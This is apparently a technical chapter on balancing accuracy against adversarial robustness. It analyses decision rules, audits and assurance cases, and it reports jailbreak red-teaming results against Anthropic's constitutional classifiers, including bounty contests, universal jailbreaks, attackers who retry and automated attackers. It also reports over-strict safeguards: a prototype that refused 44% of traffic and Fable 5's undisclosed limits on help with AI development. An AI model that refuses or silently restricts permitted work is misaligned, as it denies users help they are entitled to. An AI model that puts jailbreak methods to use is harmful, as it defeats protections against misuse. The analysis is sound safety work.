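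An operator can also start from the largest acceptable cost. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011) compares several methods for use when the chance that an animal is infected is known only to be tiny. One of them, info-gap analysis, picks the option that meets a cost target over the widest range of probabilities. The ordinary network meets a target of 0.3 per image up to an attack rate of 2.4%, the ε = 2 network meets it up to 1.4%, and the ε = 4 network never does. With a target of 0.5, the ε = 4 network has the widest range, up to 9.4%. The operator doesn't have to estimate p but does have to justify the target.

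### Problems with regret

Minimising the largest regret means taking both ends of the range equally seriously, however implausible one of them is. Savage imagines an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Someone following this rule would toss a coin to decide whether to take the bet, although almost anyone in 1954 would have bet on the engines.

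The choice can also change when an irrelevant option is added. Suppose the upper limit on p is 6%, and the operator can choose only the ordinary network or the ε = 2 network. Their largest regrets are 0.154 and 0.170, so the operator keeps the ordinary network. Adding the ε = 4 network raises the ordinary network's largest regret to 0.214, and the operator switches to the ε = 2 network. Savage attributes this objection to Chernoff, and illustrates it with a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore buys a duck instead of a chicken. Savage could accept this in a rule of thumb, but it is more awkward for an organisation that has to defend its choice, because someone could change the result by proposing a model that nobody intends to use.

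Minimising the maximum regret can even select a network that is not the best choice at any attack rate. If the attack rate is at most 5%, the ε = 1 network has the smallest maximum regret, at 0.124. A random mixture of the ordinary and ε = 2 networks would make fewer errors of both kinds than the ε = 1 network, so an operator who uses regret should consider mixtures before choosing that network.

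### Asking whether p could exceed p*

The best-guess, worst-case and regret rules all pick the same network if the whole range lies on one side of p*, so the operator often doesn't have to choose between them. For the robot, the operator only needs to ask whether attackers could plausibly alter more than 3.2% of images. The operator can be confident that they couldn't without knowing whether the true rate is nearer 0.01% or 1%.

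The same question works when k is also uncertain. Switching from the ordinary network to the ε = 4 network adds one point of natural error for every three points of adversarial error it removes, so the ε = 4 network has the lower expected loss when k times the odds of attack exceeds one third. Colleagues who disagree about k and the odds of attack can therefore check whether their estimates lead to different choices.

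*Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) uses this approach for security spending. It calculates which combinations of event probability and effectiveness would make a threat-intelligence service pay for itself. It doesn't estimate the probability for a whole industry, because public reports count broader events, such as any cyberattack, rather than the specific serious loss the service is meant to prevent. Published figures on attacks against classifiers have much the same problem.

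A break-even rate is less helpful when the operator can't tell whether the attack rate p is above it. If an operator thinks p is either 0.1% or 10%, switching to the ε = 4 network lowers expected cost only if the probability that p is 10% is above about 32%. Knowing only that 10% is possible isn't enough to decide whether to switch, so more evidence may be worth gathering.

### What an audit is worth

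Suppose the operator puts the chance that p is 10% at one in eleven, and otherwise expects it to be 0.1%. The mean is then 1%. The value of finding out more is the expected saving from choosing better:

1. Without an audit, the operator uses the ordinary network, at an expected cost of 0.162 per image.
2. With perfect knowledge, the operator would use the ordinary network if p is 0.1%, at a cost of 0.075, and the ε = 4 network if p is 10%, at a cost of 0.513. Weighting these by their chances gives 0.115.
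3. The difference is about 0.0475 per image. If a natural error costs $1 and the robot will process 100,000 images before the next review, no audit can be worth more than about $4,750.

A real audit is worth less because its sample may be unrepresentative. Suppose auditors check 50 random images and recognise every attack. Each attacked image multiplies the odds that p is 10% by 100, while each unaltered one multiplies them by about 0.9, so it takes 44 unaltered images to cancel one attack. Switching is therefore justified only if the auditors find at least two attacks. They will find fewer than two 3.4% of the time if p is 10%, and two or more about 0.1% of the time if p is 0.1%. After subtracting the expected cost of these mistakes, the audit is worth about $4,570 and takes 50 minutes at a minute per image.

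Doctors face the same question when they consider testing a patient before treatment. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2012) describes two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold, and treat without testing above the upper one. The audit also has two thresholds. If checking the 50 images costs $25, the audit is worthwhile when the chance that p is 10% lies between about one in 1,800 and 98.7%.

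The auditors don't have to decide in advance how many images to check. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick, 1949) studies decisions in which one can stop and act at any stage or pay for another observation. If the first image were an attack, the chance that p is 10% would rise from 9% to 91%, and the operator might reasonably stop there.

Under the worst-case rule, an audit has no value. Whatever the operator plans to do with the results, p could still be 10%, and then every network has an expected loss of at least 0.513. The ε = 4 network already guarantees that figure without an audit. Savage describes a person who suspects that a ladder is defective. Under this rule, the person throws the ladder away no matter how many tests indicate that it is sound, which Savage considers absurd. The operator could sensibly lower the upper limit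 on p after a clean audit and apply the rule again, but this requires judging how likely various rates are, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

The audit does lower the largest regret, from 0.170 to about 0.041 (at p near 6%), if the operator checks 50 images and switches after two attacks. Savage thought that minimising the largest regret made sense mainly when that regret was small compared with what else was at stake, and that it was usually small because observations were easy to obtain. A regret of 0.170 is hardly small, since it is more than twice the ordinary network's total loss at the low end of the range. By the 1972 edition, Savage had come to regard minimax rules in general as ill-founded.

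### Hard limits and the objection to expected cost

An operator can avoid using p and k by limiting one kind of error and minimising the other. If the operator limits natural error to 15%, the most robust ResNet-50 that qualifies is the one trained at ε = 1, and 81.1% of attacks on it succeed. A limit of 25% allows the network trained at ε = 2, which reduces attackers' success rate to 44.7%. If the operator instead allows at most 10% of attacks to succeed, none of the five networks qualifies, and the operator has to find a better model, keep attackers away from the camera or not use the robot.

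The argument for hard limits is strongest when expected cost seems to be the wrong standard. Averaging suits losses that recur and balance out over time, but not a loss that bankrupts the company. It also seems wrong for harms to people who never agreed to the risk. If an attacker steers the robot into a passer-by, the passer-by is injured for the sake of a more accurate network that benefited the operator. On this view, no number of correctly read gestures compensates for that injury, so it is a mistake to weigh them against each other at any value of k. Some laws set hard limits on risk of this kind.

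Savage defends a related position, although he generally favoured probabilities based on personal judgement. He argues that a person may fairly reject an option with a lower expected loss if their probabilities are too vague to rely on and they know they can bear the largest loss from the option they prefer. This argument depends on that largest loss being small, so it helps little when every option could end in disaster.

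Defenders of expected cost reply that refusing to trade still sets a price. Suppose the operator insists on the lowest available adversarial error, whatever happens to accuracy, and so chooses ε = 4 over the ordinary network. For each successful attack it prevents, the robot makes

(1 − p) / (3p)

additional natural errors. That is 33 natural errors if p is 1%, 333 if p is 0.1% and about 333,000 if p is one in a million. If each error wastes a minute of somebody's time, the operator in the last case spends more than 5,500 hours to prevent one attack. Some natural errors could also injure people, for instance when the robot misreads "disable" and keeps moving. A ban on trading away robustness may then impose more harm on bystanders than it prevents.

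The reply is right that a limit trades natural errors against attacks, but some limits can still be reasonable. A passer-by can object to a risk even if the operator's total costs are low, and a company can sensibly refuse any risk of ruin above a certain level. Such limits should apply to harm from natural errors as well as from attacks. The operator can use them to rule out unacceptable models, then apply the cost rule to the rest. Calculating how many natural errors a limit trades for each attack is still useful because it shows when the limit is absurd, as it clearly is at 333,000.

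### What a limit on natural error costs in robustness

An organisation may prefer to protect accuracy, for example by promising customers that hardening a classifier will add hardly any errors on unattacked data. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, calculated how much robustness an organisation loses by keeping such a promise. They judge each training method by its worst performance over a broad class of possible data, and measure error with and without attacks relative to the Bayes classifier's natural error.

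Let t be the most extra natural error that the organisation allows, and ε the largest change an attacker can make. In one simple case, each input is a single number between 0 and 1, the probability of each label changes gradually with the input, and inputs with almost evenly balanced labels are fairly common. The theorem then gives the lowest extra error from attacks that any method can guarantee. Constants are left out, as is a term that shrinks as the training set grows:

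| Limit on extra natural error | Extra error from attacks |
|---|---|
| t up to ε^(3/2) | ε^(1/2) |
| t between ε^(3/2) and ε^(3/4) | ε · t^(−1/3) |
| t above ε^(3/4) | ε^(3/4) |

With ε = 0.01 and the constants treated as 1, tightening the limit from 3.2 percentage points to 0.1 raises the extra error caused by attacks from 3.2 points to 10. Within that range, halving the limit raises this error by 26%. Loosening the limit beyond 3.2 points does not make the classifier more robust.

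Robustness and accuracy on unaltered inputs conflict where the more likely label changes repeatedly over short distances. If a classifier follows these changes, many inputs lie close to a boundary that an attacker can push them across. It can instead give one label throughout the region, which is more stable but wrong more often on unaltered inputs. A strict limit on natural error forces the classifier to follow more of the changes.

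Zhang, Peng and Yang also show that, for a range of attack sizes, no method can achieve the best possible rate of improvement on both errors as the number of training examples n grows. In their example, ε shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). If natural error has to fall as fast as possible, the extra error under attack falls only as n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−3/8) without that requirement. The ratio of these two rates is n^(1/24), which is about 1.6 for 50,000 examples and reaches 2 only at 17 million, so the requirement slows improvement under attack only modestly in this example. The training set also has to be large enough, because below a certain t no method can meet the limit.

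A simulation with 3,000 examples showed the same general pattern. As the limit rose from 2 to 10 percentage points, the extra error under attack stayed nearly constant, then fell, then levelled off. For each limit, the researchers picked the best of many fitted classifiers using the true error rates, which an organisation would have to estimate.

The theorem concerns the worst data in a broad class, so it can't be used to predict how much robustness a particular image classifier would lose. The curve of adversarial error against the limit on natural error is more useful. Among the gesture networks, raising the limit from 15% to 25% lowers adversarial error by 36 percentage points, while raising it beyond 31.4% has no effect because the most robust network already meets it. An organisation should plot this curve for its own models before it commits to a limit, since a slightly looser limit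 may allow a much more robust classifier.

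## Setting the strictness of language-model safeguards

A public chatbot needs a safeguard to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and its developer has to decide how strict the safeguard should be. A natural error here is a harmless request that the safeguard blocks or passes to a weaker model. An adversarial error, or jailbreak, is a harmful request that the chatbot answers because the user has disguised it. The attack rate p is the share of requests that users disguise this way. Small error rates matter when a chatbot has very many users, because a safeguard that wrongly refuses 0.38% of requests turns away 38,000 in every ten million.

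### Thresholds and activation budgets

The simplest setting is a threshold. A separate classifier scores how likely each conversation is to be harmful, and the system blocks any that score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold requires no retraining and stops more jailbreaks, but it also blocks more harmless requests.

A developer can also train the language model itself to resist disguised requests, but text has no agreed equivalent of 8/255. A user can replace every word of a request without changing what it asks for, while changing one word can make a dangerous request harmless. Latent adversarial training avoids the problem by altering the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. If h is the part of the network before a chosen layer and g is the part after it, training solves

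minimise over θ: E[ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ]

This is ordinary adversarial training with the perturbation δ applied inside the network instead of to the input. For a harmful request x, the right answer y is a refusal. The developer also trains on harmless requests so the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

This ε is hard to interpret. Activations differ in size between layers and models, so the same value can be negligible in one network and overwhelming in another. There is also no known way to work out which rewordings it covers, so a developer has to choose it by search, as with β. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) consider it unclear whether activation-based methods can, on their own, match separate classifiers against universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject.

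### How constitutional classifiers work

Sharma and colleagues work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They built their safeguard in four steps:

1. Write a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
2. Have a language model write requests and answers in every category, then translate, paraphrase and disguise them.
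3. Train one classifier on users' requests and another on the model's answers. The second scores each answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.
4. Try many pairs of thresholds and keep the pair that catches the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false alarms. On everyday conversations with several turns, for example, refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points.

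Step 4 sets a hard limit on false alarms, so it uses neither p nor k.

An early prototype safeguard was so strict that it refused about 44% of real traffic. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could make the protected model answer ten forbidden questions about weapons. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, but none found a single jailbreak that got all ten answered, even when answers with half the detail of an unrestricted model's counted.

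The researchers then trained smaller classifiers to block information about chemical weapons, and tested them on 5,681 versions of ten questions, disguised in ways absent from the training data. To count as a success, an attempt had to produce an answer covering at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answers, and meet other conditions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

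### Break-even attack rates

These figures give a Δe of 0.38 points and a Δa of 81.6 points. The table applies the cost rule to them and to three other sets of results from Sharma and colleagues. The last two rows use prompts written by contest participants, and the prototype's row counts all its refusals as added errors.

| Safeguard and test | Δe | Δa | p*, k = 1 | p*, k = 10 | p*, k = 100 | p*, k = 10,000 |
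|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical-weapons version, all users | 0.38 | 81.6 | 0.46% | 0.047% | 0.0047% | 0.000047% |
| Same version, conversations about chemistry | 3.4 | 81.6 | 4.0% | 0.41% | 0.042% | 0.00042% |
| Improved version for all the weapons in the contest | 1.74 | 13.5 | 11% | 1.3% | 0.13% | 0.0013% |
| Prototype | 44 | 13.5 | 77% | 25% | 3.2% | 0.033% |

The prototype is worthwhile only if attacks are common or k is very large. The first row is much more favourable, but Anthropic notes that its 0.38-point increase, which represents only 19 conversations, was not statistically significant. If the true increase were twice as large, every rate in that row would double.

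Computing costs also matter when k is small. If computing an answer costs 1% as much as the harm from a wrongful refusal, the 23.7% increase in computing cost raises p* in the first row from 0.46% to 0.75% at k = 1.

The value of Δa depends heavily on the prompts. To build the automated test, the researchers removed prompts that failed on a model without safety training, which partly explains the 86%. The participants' prompts succeeded only 14% of the time before the classifiers were added, probably because many had changed the meaning of the questions. If real attackers' prompts succeed equally rarely, p* for the chemical-weapons version is about 2.7% at k = 1, six times the figure in the table. The automated test also covers only ten questions in one subject, and its fixed prompts don't represent attackers who learn from each refusal.

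Natural errors affect some users much more than others, which the average refusal rate does not show. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A professional chemist would therefore be wrongly flagged far more often than the average user.

### Attackers who retry

A chatbot user whose request is refused can immediately try again. If each attempt independently had a 4.4% chance of success, an attacker would have an 89% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker may repeat the same mistake or learn from it.

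In February 2025, Anthropic tested how well its classifiers withstood persistent attackers by holding a week-long public demonstration. In it, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get eight questions answered. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack because an automated grader immediately showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, Anthropic could also investigate people who repeatedly triggered them.

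Of the participants, 1.2% got everything answered. Whether this figure or the 4.4% belongs in the cost rule depends on how the harm arises. If one answer is enough to do harm, the rule should count requests. If a weapon requires a long series of correct answers, it makes more sense to count attackers, and k then has to be the cost of one attacker's complete success. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the same technique works at every step.

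Providers can also discourage retries by charging for failed attempts. Anthropic bills users for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks, according to its autumn 2026 help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. It does so only in the categories where false alarms are rarest, because honest users whose requests are wrongly blocked also pay.

### The 2026 successor

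Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two separate classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together. To save computation, they added a probe, a simple formula that scores the activations Claude has already computed. The probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. A false alarm by the probe therefore uses some extra computation but doesn't by itself cause a refusal.

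| System | Added computing cost, 2025 design = 100 | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for requests and answers | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system's saving in computation is large, with an overhead of about 1%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from the 0.38% measured in 2025 to 0.05%. The drop is about a third relative to the rebuilt 2025 design in the table, and both intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one. The 0.05% includes any requests that the system was right to refuse, so the natural error may be lower.

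The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than it appears in the table. Testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Experts outside the contest also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that had no probe, though only with substantial effort and automated tools.

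Cunningham and colleagues don't give success rates for the final system with and without its classifiers on the same prompts, so the system's p* is unknown. If the final system prevented as many jailbreaks as the first version, its p* would be 0.06% at k = 1.

### Routing requests to a weaker model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that flagged suspicious requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, as well as apparent attempts to copy the model's abilities. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests instead, and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, counting both correct flags and false alarms. Anthropic acknowledged that it had made the safeguards stricter than ideal to release the model sooner. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, called them "a little too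 trigger-happy for launch".

Routing a session to a weaker model makes each natural error less harmful than refusing would. If getting the weaker model's answer is a tenth as bad as a refusal, routing 5% of sessions does no more harm than refusing 0.5%. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that the practical alternative to using Opus for 5% of requests was using it for all of them. This is a good argument for releasing Fable 5 with strict safeguards instead of withholding it, but it doesn't show that the safeguards had to stay so strict.

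Anthropic changed the safeguards several times over the next three months. At first, it limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling users. Two days after launch, it apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the limits visible (Willison, 2026). A natural error is worse when it is hidden because the user doesn't know to look for help elsewhere.

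Anthropic next made the safeguards stricter, after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite them. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

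Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, so blocking this method probably prevented little direct harm. The stricter classifier is easier to justify if k includes the harm from another suspension, since the first one left all users without the model for nearly three weeks.

In August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. The new classifier still generally flagged dangerous requests in Anthropic's tests. If it catches as many jailbreaks as before, Anthropic has improved the classifier and not just made its threshold more lenient. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design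 still went to a weaker model.

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's cybersecurity safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than those of the less capable Claude Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin because a more capable model can do more harm if misused. Fable 5.1 resisted attack about as well as Fable 5 in a test where an automated attacker could make 400 calls to the model, see when it was blocked and return to an earlier point to try something else. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, ran its own automated attacker on 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information on two.

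According to the same document, written instructions can change the model's strictness even without these classifiers. Without instructions, Fable 5.1 gave unsafe answers to 5.33% of harmful requests and refused no harmless requests on sensitive subjects. With the instructions used on Anthropic's website, it gave unsafe answers to 0.47% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the harmless ones. The instructions therefore reduce expected harm if more than 6.5% of sensitive requests are harmful at k = 1, or more than 0.07% at k = 100. The requests were mostly undisguised, so these results provide little evidence about jailbreaks.

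### When the cost ratio dominates

Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests at launch because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs $1, a catastrophe costs $10 billion and one successful jailbreak in a million leads to a catastrophe. Then k, the expected cost of a successful jailbreak relative to that of a wrongful refusal, is 10,000, and the chemical-weapons classifiers are worthwhile if more than one request in 2.1 million is an attack. To show that attacks are rarer than that, auditors would have to check 6.4 million random requests without finding an attack. If one successful jailbreak in a thousand leads to a catastrophe, k is 10 million and the break-even attack rate is one in 2.1 billion. Nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe to within a factor of a thousand, so the uncertainty in k matters far more than a few tenths of a percentage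 point in the refusal rate.

With k this large, the rule favours almost any safeguard that works. This doesn't by itself justify blocking a whole subject, because blocking an answer that the attacker could easily get from a weaker model or a textbook prevents little harm.

Wrongful refusals can also be very costly, especially in medicine. If one wrongly blocked biology request in a billion delays a treatment worth $10 billion, the average cost of a wrongful refusal rises from $1 to $11, and k falls from 10,000 to about 900. A developer who counts unlikely catastrophes from jailbreaks should also count unlikely losses from wrongful refusals.

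## Justifying the choice in an assurance case

An organisation may have to defend its chosen operating point to people who did not help choose it, such as a regulator, a customer or its own board. An assurance case lays out the reasoning in steps, so that a reviewer who disagrees can point to the step that fails.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers usually draw assurance cases as diagrams, in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). In both, the author puts the main claim at the top and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

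| Part of the case | Name in GSN | Name in CAE | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that someone could dispute | Goal | Claim | Few attacks on the classifier succeed |
| The reason why lower statements support it | Strategy | Argument | Successes are rare if attacks are rare and most of them fail |
| A document or test result | Solution | Evidence | The report of a random audit |
| The conditions in which the statement applies | Context | Other | Images uploaded through the company's website |
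| Something the reasoning depends on | Assumption | Side-claim | Attackers don't have a copy of the model |

GSN and CAE treat assumptions more differently than the last row suggests. GSN has a symbol for an assumption that the author states without support. In CAE, an assumption that needs justifying becomes a side-claim with its own argument and evidence.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists five kinds of step that a CAE argument can use. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. Concretion replaces a vague term such as "acceptable risk" with a definite one. Calculation derives one value from others, as the cost rule does. Evidence incorporation attaches a result to the claim it directly supports. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent. It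 needs the most care here because a model's results on benchmark images can be a poor guide to its results on the images users send.

### One model has to satisfy both claims

Safety engineers and security engineers often write separate cases. The safety case relies on clean accuracy, since most inputs are unaltered, and the security case relies on robust accuracy. Both cases can be convincing even if they describe different models. This mistake is easy to make with Hou and Liu's Threat Conditional Network, because its best clean accuracy and best robust accuracy come from different settings.

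The safety and security claims can also conflict. Suppose the operator of the gesture-controlled robot needs 80% accuracy on ordinary images for safety, and for security wants no more than half of attacks to succeed. The ResNet-50 networks trained at ε = 0 and ε = 1 meet the safety requirement, and those trained at 2, 4 and 8 meet the security requirement, but none meets both. The ViT-Large network with adversarial weight perturbation does, so the operator should change the architecture before relaxing either requirement.

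A single assurance case with a top-level claim about combined risk avoids both problems if all the evidence comes from the exact model and settings in use.

### An argument fragment for an online lender

Suppose an online lender uses an image classifier to check documents that applicants upload, and forgers sometimes alter the pixels to get a false document accepted. The lender will accept a classifier that misreads at most 5% of honest documents and lets at most 100 attacks succeed per 100,000 documents. Each misread honest document costs $10, made up of $3 in staff time for the lender and $7 in trouble for the applicant. A successful fraud costs $1,000, which is 100 times as much, so k is 100.

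Auditors check 25,000 random documents and find 40 attacks, an attack rate of 0.16% (95% interval 0.11% to 0.22%). For simplicity, we assume the three candidate models have the same error rates on these documents as on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Natural error | Adversarial error | Successful attacks per 100,000 documents | Expected cost per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary model | 0.50% | 100% | 114 to 218 | 0.165 |
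| MixedNUTS | 4.81% | 30.29% | 35 to 66 | 0.096 |
| Large network | 6.32% | 26.29% | 30 to 57 | 0.105 |

The costs are in units of one natural error and assume an attack rate of 0.16%. MixedNUTS is the only model that meets both limits, and it has the lowest expected cost.

The lender's top claim is that MixedNUTS, at its current settings, keeps the combined harm from natural errors and attacks acceptable for documents uploaded through the lender's website. The context includes the two limits and the kinds of forger the lender expects. The lender also assumes that changing models won't make forgers attack more often. Five sub-claims support the top claim, each with evidence and at least one defeater.

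| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The lender measured the frontier with strong attacks | Results for every candidate under AutoAttack and under an attack designed for that candidate | Someone finds a better attack on MixedNUTS |
| The attack rate is between 0.11% and 0.22% | The audit of 25,000 documents | The auditors missed some attacks |
| The people entitled to set the costs did so | Dated minutes, fraud losses and a survey of applicants | Someone picked the cost ratio to fit the answer |
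| The lender compared the alternatives | Results for all three models and a review of access controls | A cheaper control outside the model would do more |
| The choice survives stated changes in p and k | A calculation for every p in the audited range and every k from 55 to 170 | Many forgers use methods that the training doesn't cover |

If the five sub-claims hold, the top claim follows by calculation. The assurance case also needs to quantify the defeaters, because a reviewer has to know how large a flaw must be to matter.

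A better attack could overturn the choice quite easily. At the top of the audited range, the large network would become the better choice if MixedNUTS's adversarial error rose by three points and the large network's stayed the same. Such a change is plausible, since one model on RobustBench lost 2.2 points under an attack better suited to its design.

If the auditors recognise only 60% of attacks, the true attack rate could be as high as 0.36%. MixedNUTS would still be the best choice available because it would have the lowest expected cost, but up to 110 attacks per 100,000 documents would succeed. That is over the limit, so the lender would have no grounds to call the risk acceptable.

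A reviewer would find it hard to tell whether the lender chose the cost ratio, k, to justify a model it already preferred, because each candidate is cheapest at some values of k. Throughout the audited range, the ordinary model is cheapest if k is below 28, MixedNUTS if k is between 55 and 170, and the large network if k is above 330. A lender that left out the applicants' $7 would get a k of 333 and could justify the large network. A reviewer might also suspect the limits, since the 5% limit admits MixedNUTS and excludes the large network. Signatures on the costs wouldn't show that the lender chose them fairly. Minutes showing that it fixed the costs and limits before anyone saw the test results would be much better evidence. The lender could also ask a second group to estimate the costs without telling them which model each estimate would favour.

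The lender's finance staff can set the cost of a fraud, but they aren't entitled to decide alone how much trouble an applicant should put up with. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers of general-purpose AI who follow the code must allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code isn't written for lenders, but a lender could divide the work similarly, with one person owning the risk and approving k and another checking how that person chose it.

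The review of alternatives may be the weakest part of this case. A lender that compared only classifiers would miss options such as making applicants log in through their bank. If that kept out 90% of forgers, the expected cost with the ordinary model would fall to 0.021 plus the cost of the inconvenience. This would be better than MixedNUTS if the login cost less than about 75 cents per honest document.

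The last defeater concerns forgers who blur or crop a document, as many of the phishers in Apruzzese and colleagues' study did with logos. If such changes got past all three models, the lender would exceed its limit on successful attacks at the top of the audited range if more than 22% of forgers used them. The lender can check this by sorting the audit's 40 attacks by method. Nine or more attacks that used blurring or cropping would put the top claim in doubt.

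### Looking for defeaters

The lender can answer a defeater by adding new evidence or by narrowing the claim, for instance to cover only forgers who make small pixel changes. It should keep any defeater it can't answer in the case, along with the name of the person who accepted it.

Finding defeaters is harder than recording them, and people who write assurance cases have little reason to look for flaws in their own argument. Hoping to make the search more systematic, Gohar and colleagues (2025) reviewed twenty years of literature and sorted the defeaters they found into seven broad categories in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. Someone reviewing a classifier should add questions about attackers to any general list, such as whether anyone has designed an attack for this particular model.

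Researchers have begun to write assurance cases for language models as well. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Momcilovic et al., 2024) presents two examples, which arrange a model's defences as layers of safeguards at different stages of its use, with a further layer for managing risks that change over time. Such a case needs a claim about wrongful refusals as well as one about robustness. A robustness claim alone would have favoured Anthropic's prototype safeguard, even though it refused about 44% of real traffic.

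### What AMLAS requires developers to record

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for building a safety case while developing a machine-learning component. The method has six stages, from defining the scope to deployment, and each stage ends with a GSN template for the developers to fill in.

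The choice of operating point belongs to the fourth stage, model learning. Developers start by choosing a type of model and recording why it suits the task. They then train many candidates with different settings and test them on data kept out of training. Throughout, they keep a development log that justifies every key decision and describes its effect on performance or robustness. They might record, for example, that they set a classification threshold to keep false positives below a certain number.

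Developers then select the model that best meets the requirements, which may conflict. Hawkins and colleagues treat this as a choice among several models on a Pareto front, of which the accuracy-robustness frontier is one example. In their example, five models all reach the minimum accuracy for each of ten kinds of object, but each model is better than the others at one kind. The developers have to decide which kinds matter most, which may differ between rural and urban roads. The log then serves as evidence that the type of model, its parameters and the development process were each appropriate.

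The log is most useful if developers write it as they work. A log written after the choice can make the winning model look like the obvious one, and a reviewer could not tell how many other settings the developers tried. The fifth stage partly protects against this because it requires a separate set of verification data that the developers never see. A candidate that won by luck on the first test data will probably do worse on the verification data.

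Hawkins and colleagues also want developers to translate ε into terms that matter in use. A proof that a network withstands pixel changes below 0.06 for one image is little help to someone who needs to know how the network performs in rain. For a network that guides a vehicle, they suggest expressing the result as a change in steering angle. The lender could similarly show its fraud investigators what a forger can achieve with changes of eight brightness steps, and whether those changes remain after the forger prints and photographs the document.

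AMLAS covers only part of what the lender needs. Its robustness tests mainly concern noise and adverse conditions, and it takes acceptable risk targets from the safety process for the whole system. The lender would have to add the attack rate, the cost ratio and the limits, and connect them to the model selection.

### Weighting robustness by how often inputs occur

Robust accuracy on a test set gives every image equal weight. In use, some kinds of input are far more common than others, and a weakness matters more where inputs are common. Dong and colleagues built a reliability model around this idea:

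1. Divide the possible inputs into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same true label.
2. Use data from operation to estimate Opᵢ, the probability that the next input falls in cell i.
3. Classify random points from each cell to estimate λᵢ, the share of the cell that the classifier gets wrong.
4. Combine the results into the probability that the classifier gets the next input wrong:

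λ = Σ over i of Opᵢ · λᵢ

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of points in half of the cells and 20% in the other half. The unweighted average is 10.5%. If 90% of inputs fall in the first half, λ is 2.9%.

Dong and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial task, in which each input was a point in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The unweighted error was 0.30% and λ was 0.49%. The classifier made most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where inputs were most common.

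Photographs have far too many possible cells to check this way, so the researchers used a second network to compress each image into a few numbers, then used those numbers to estimate how common different images were. They then tested a random selection of small regions around real images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the ordinary test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered λ. The regions allowed changes of about 25 brightness steps, so this result is relevant only to very noisy cameras.

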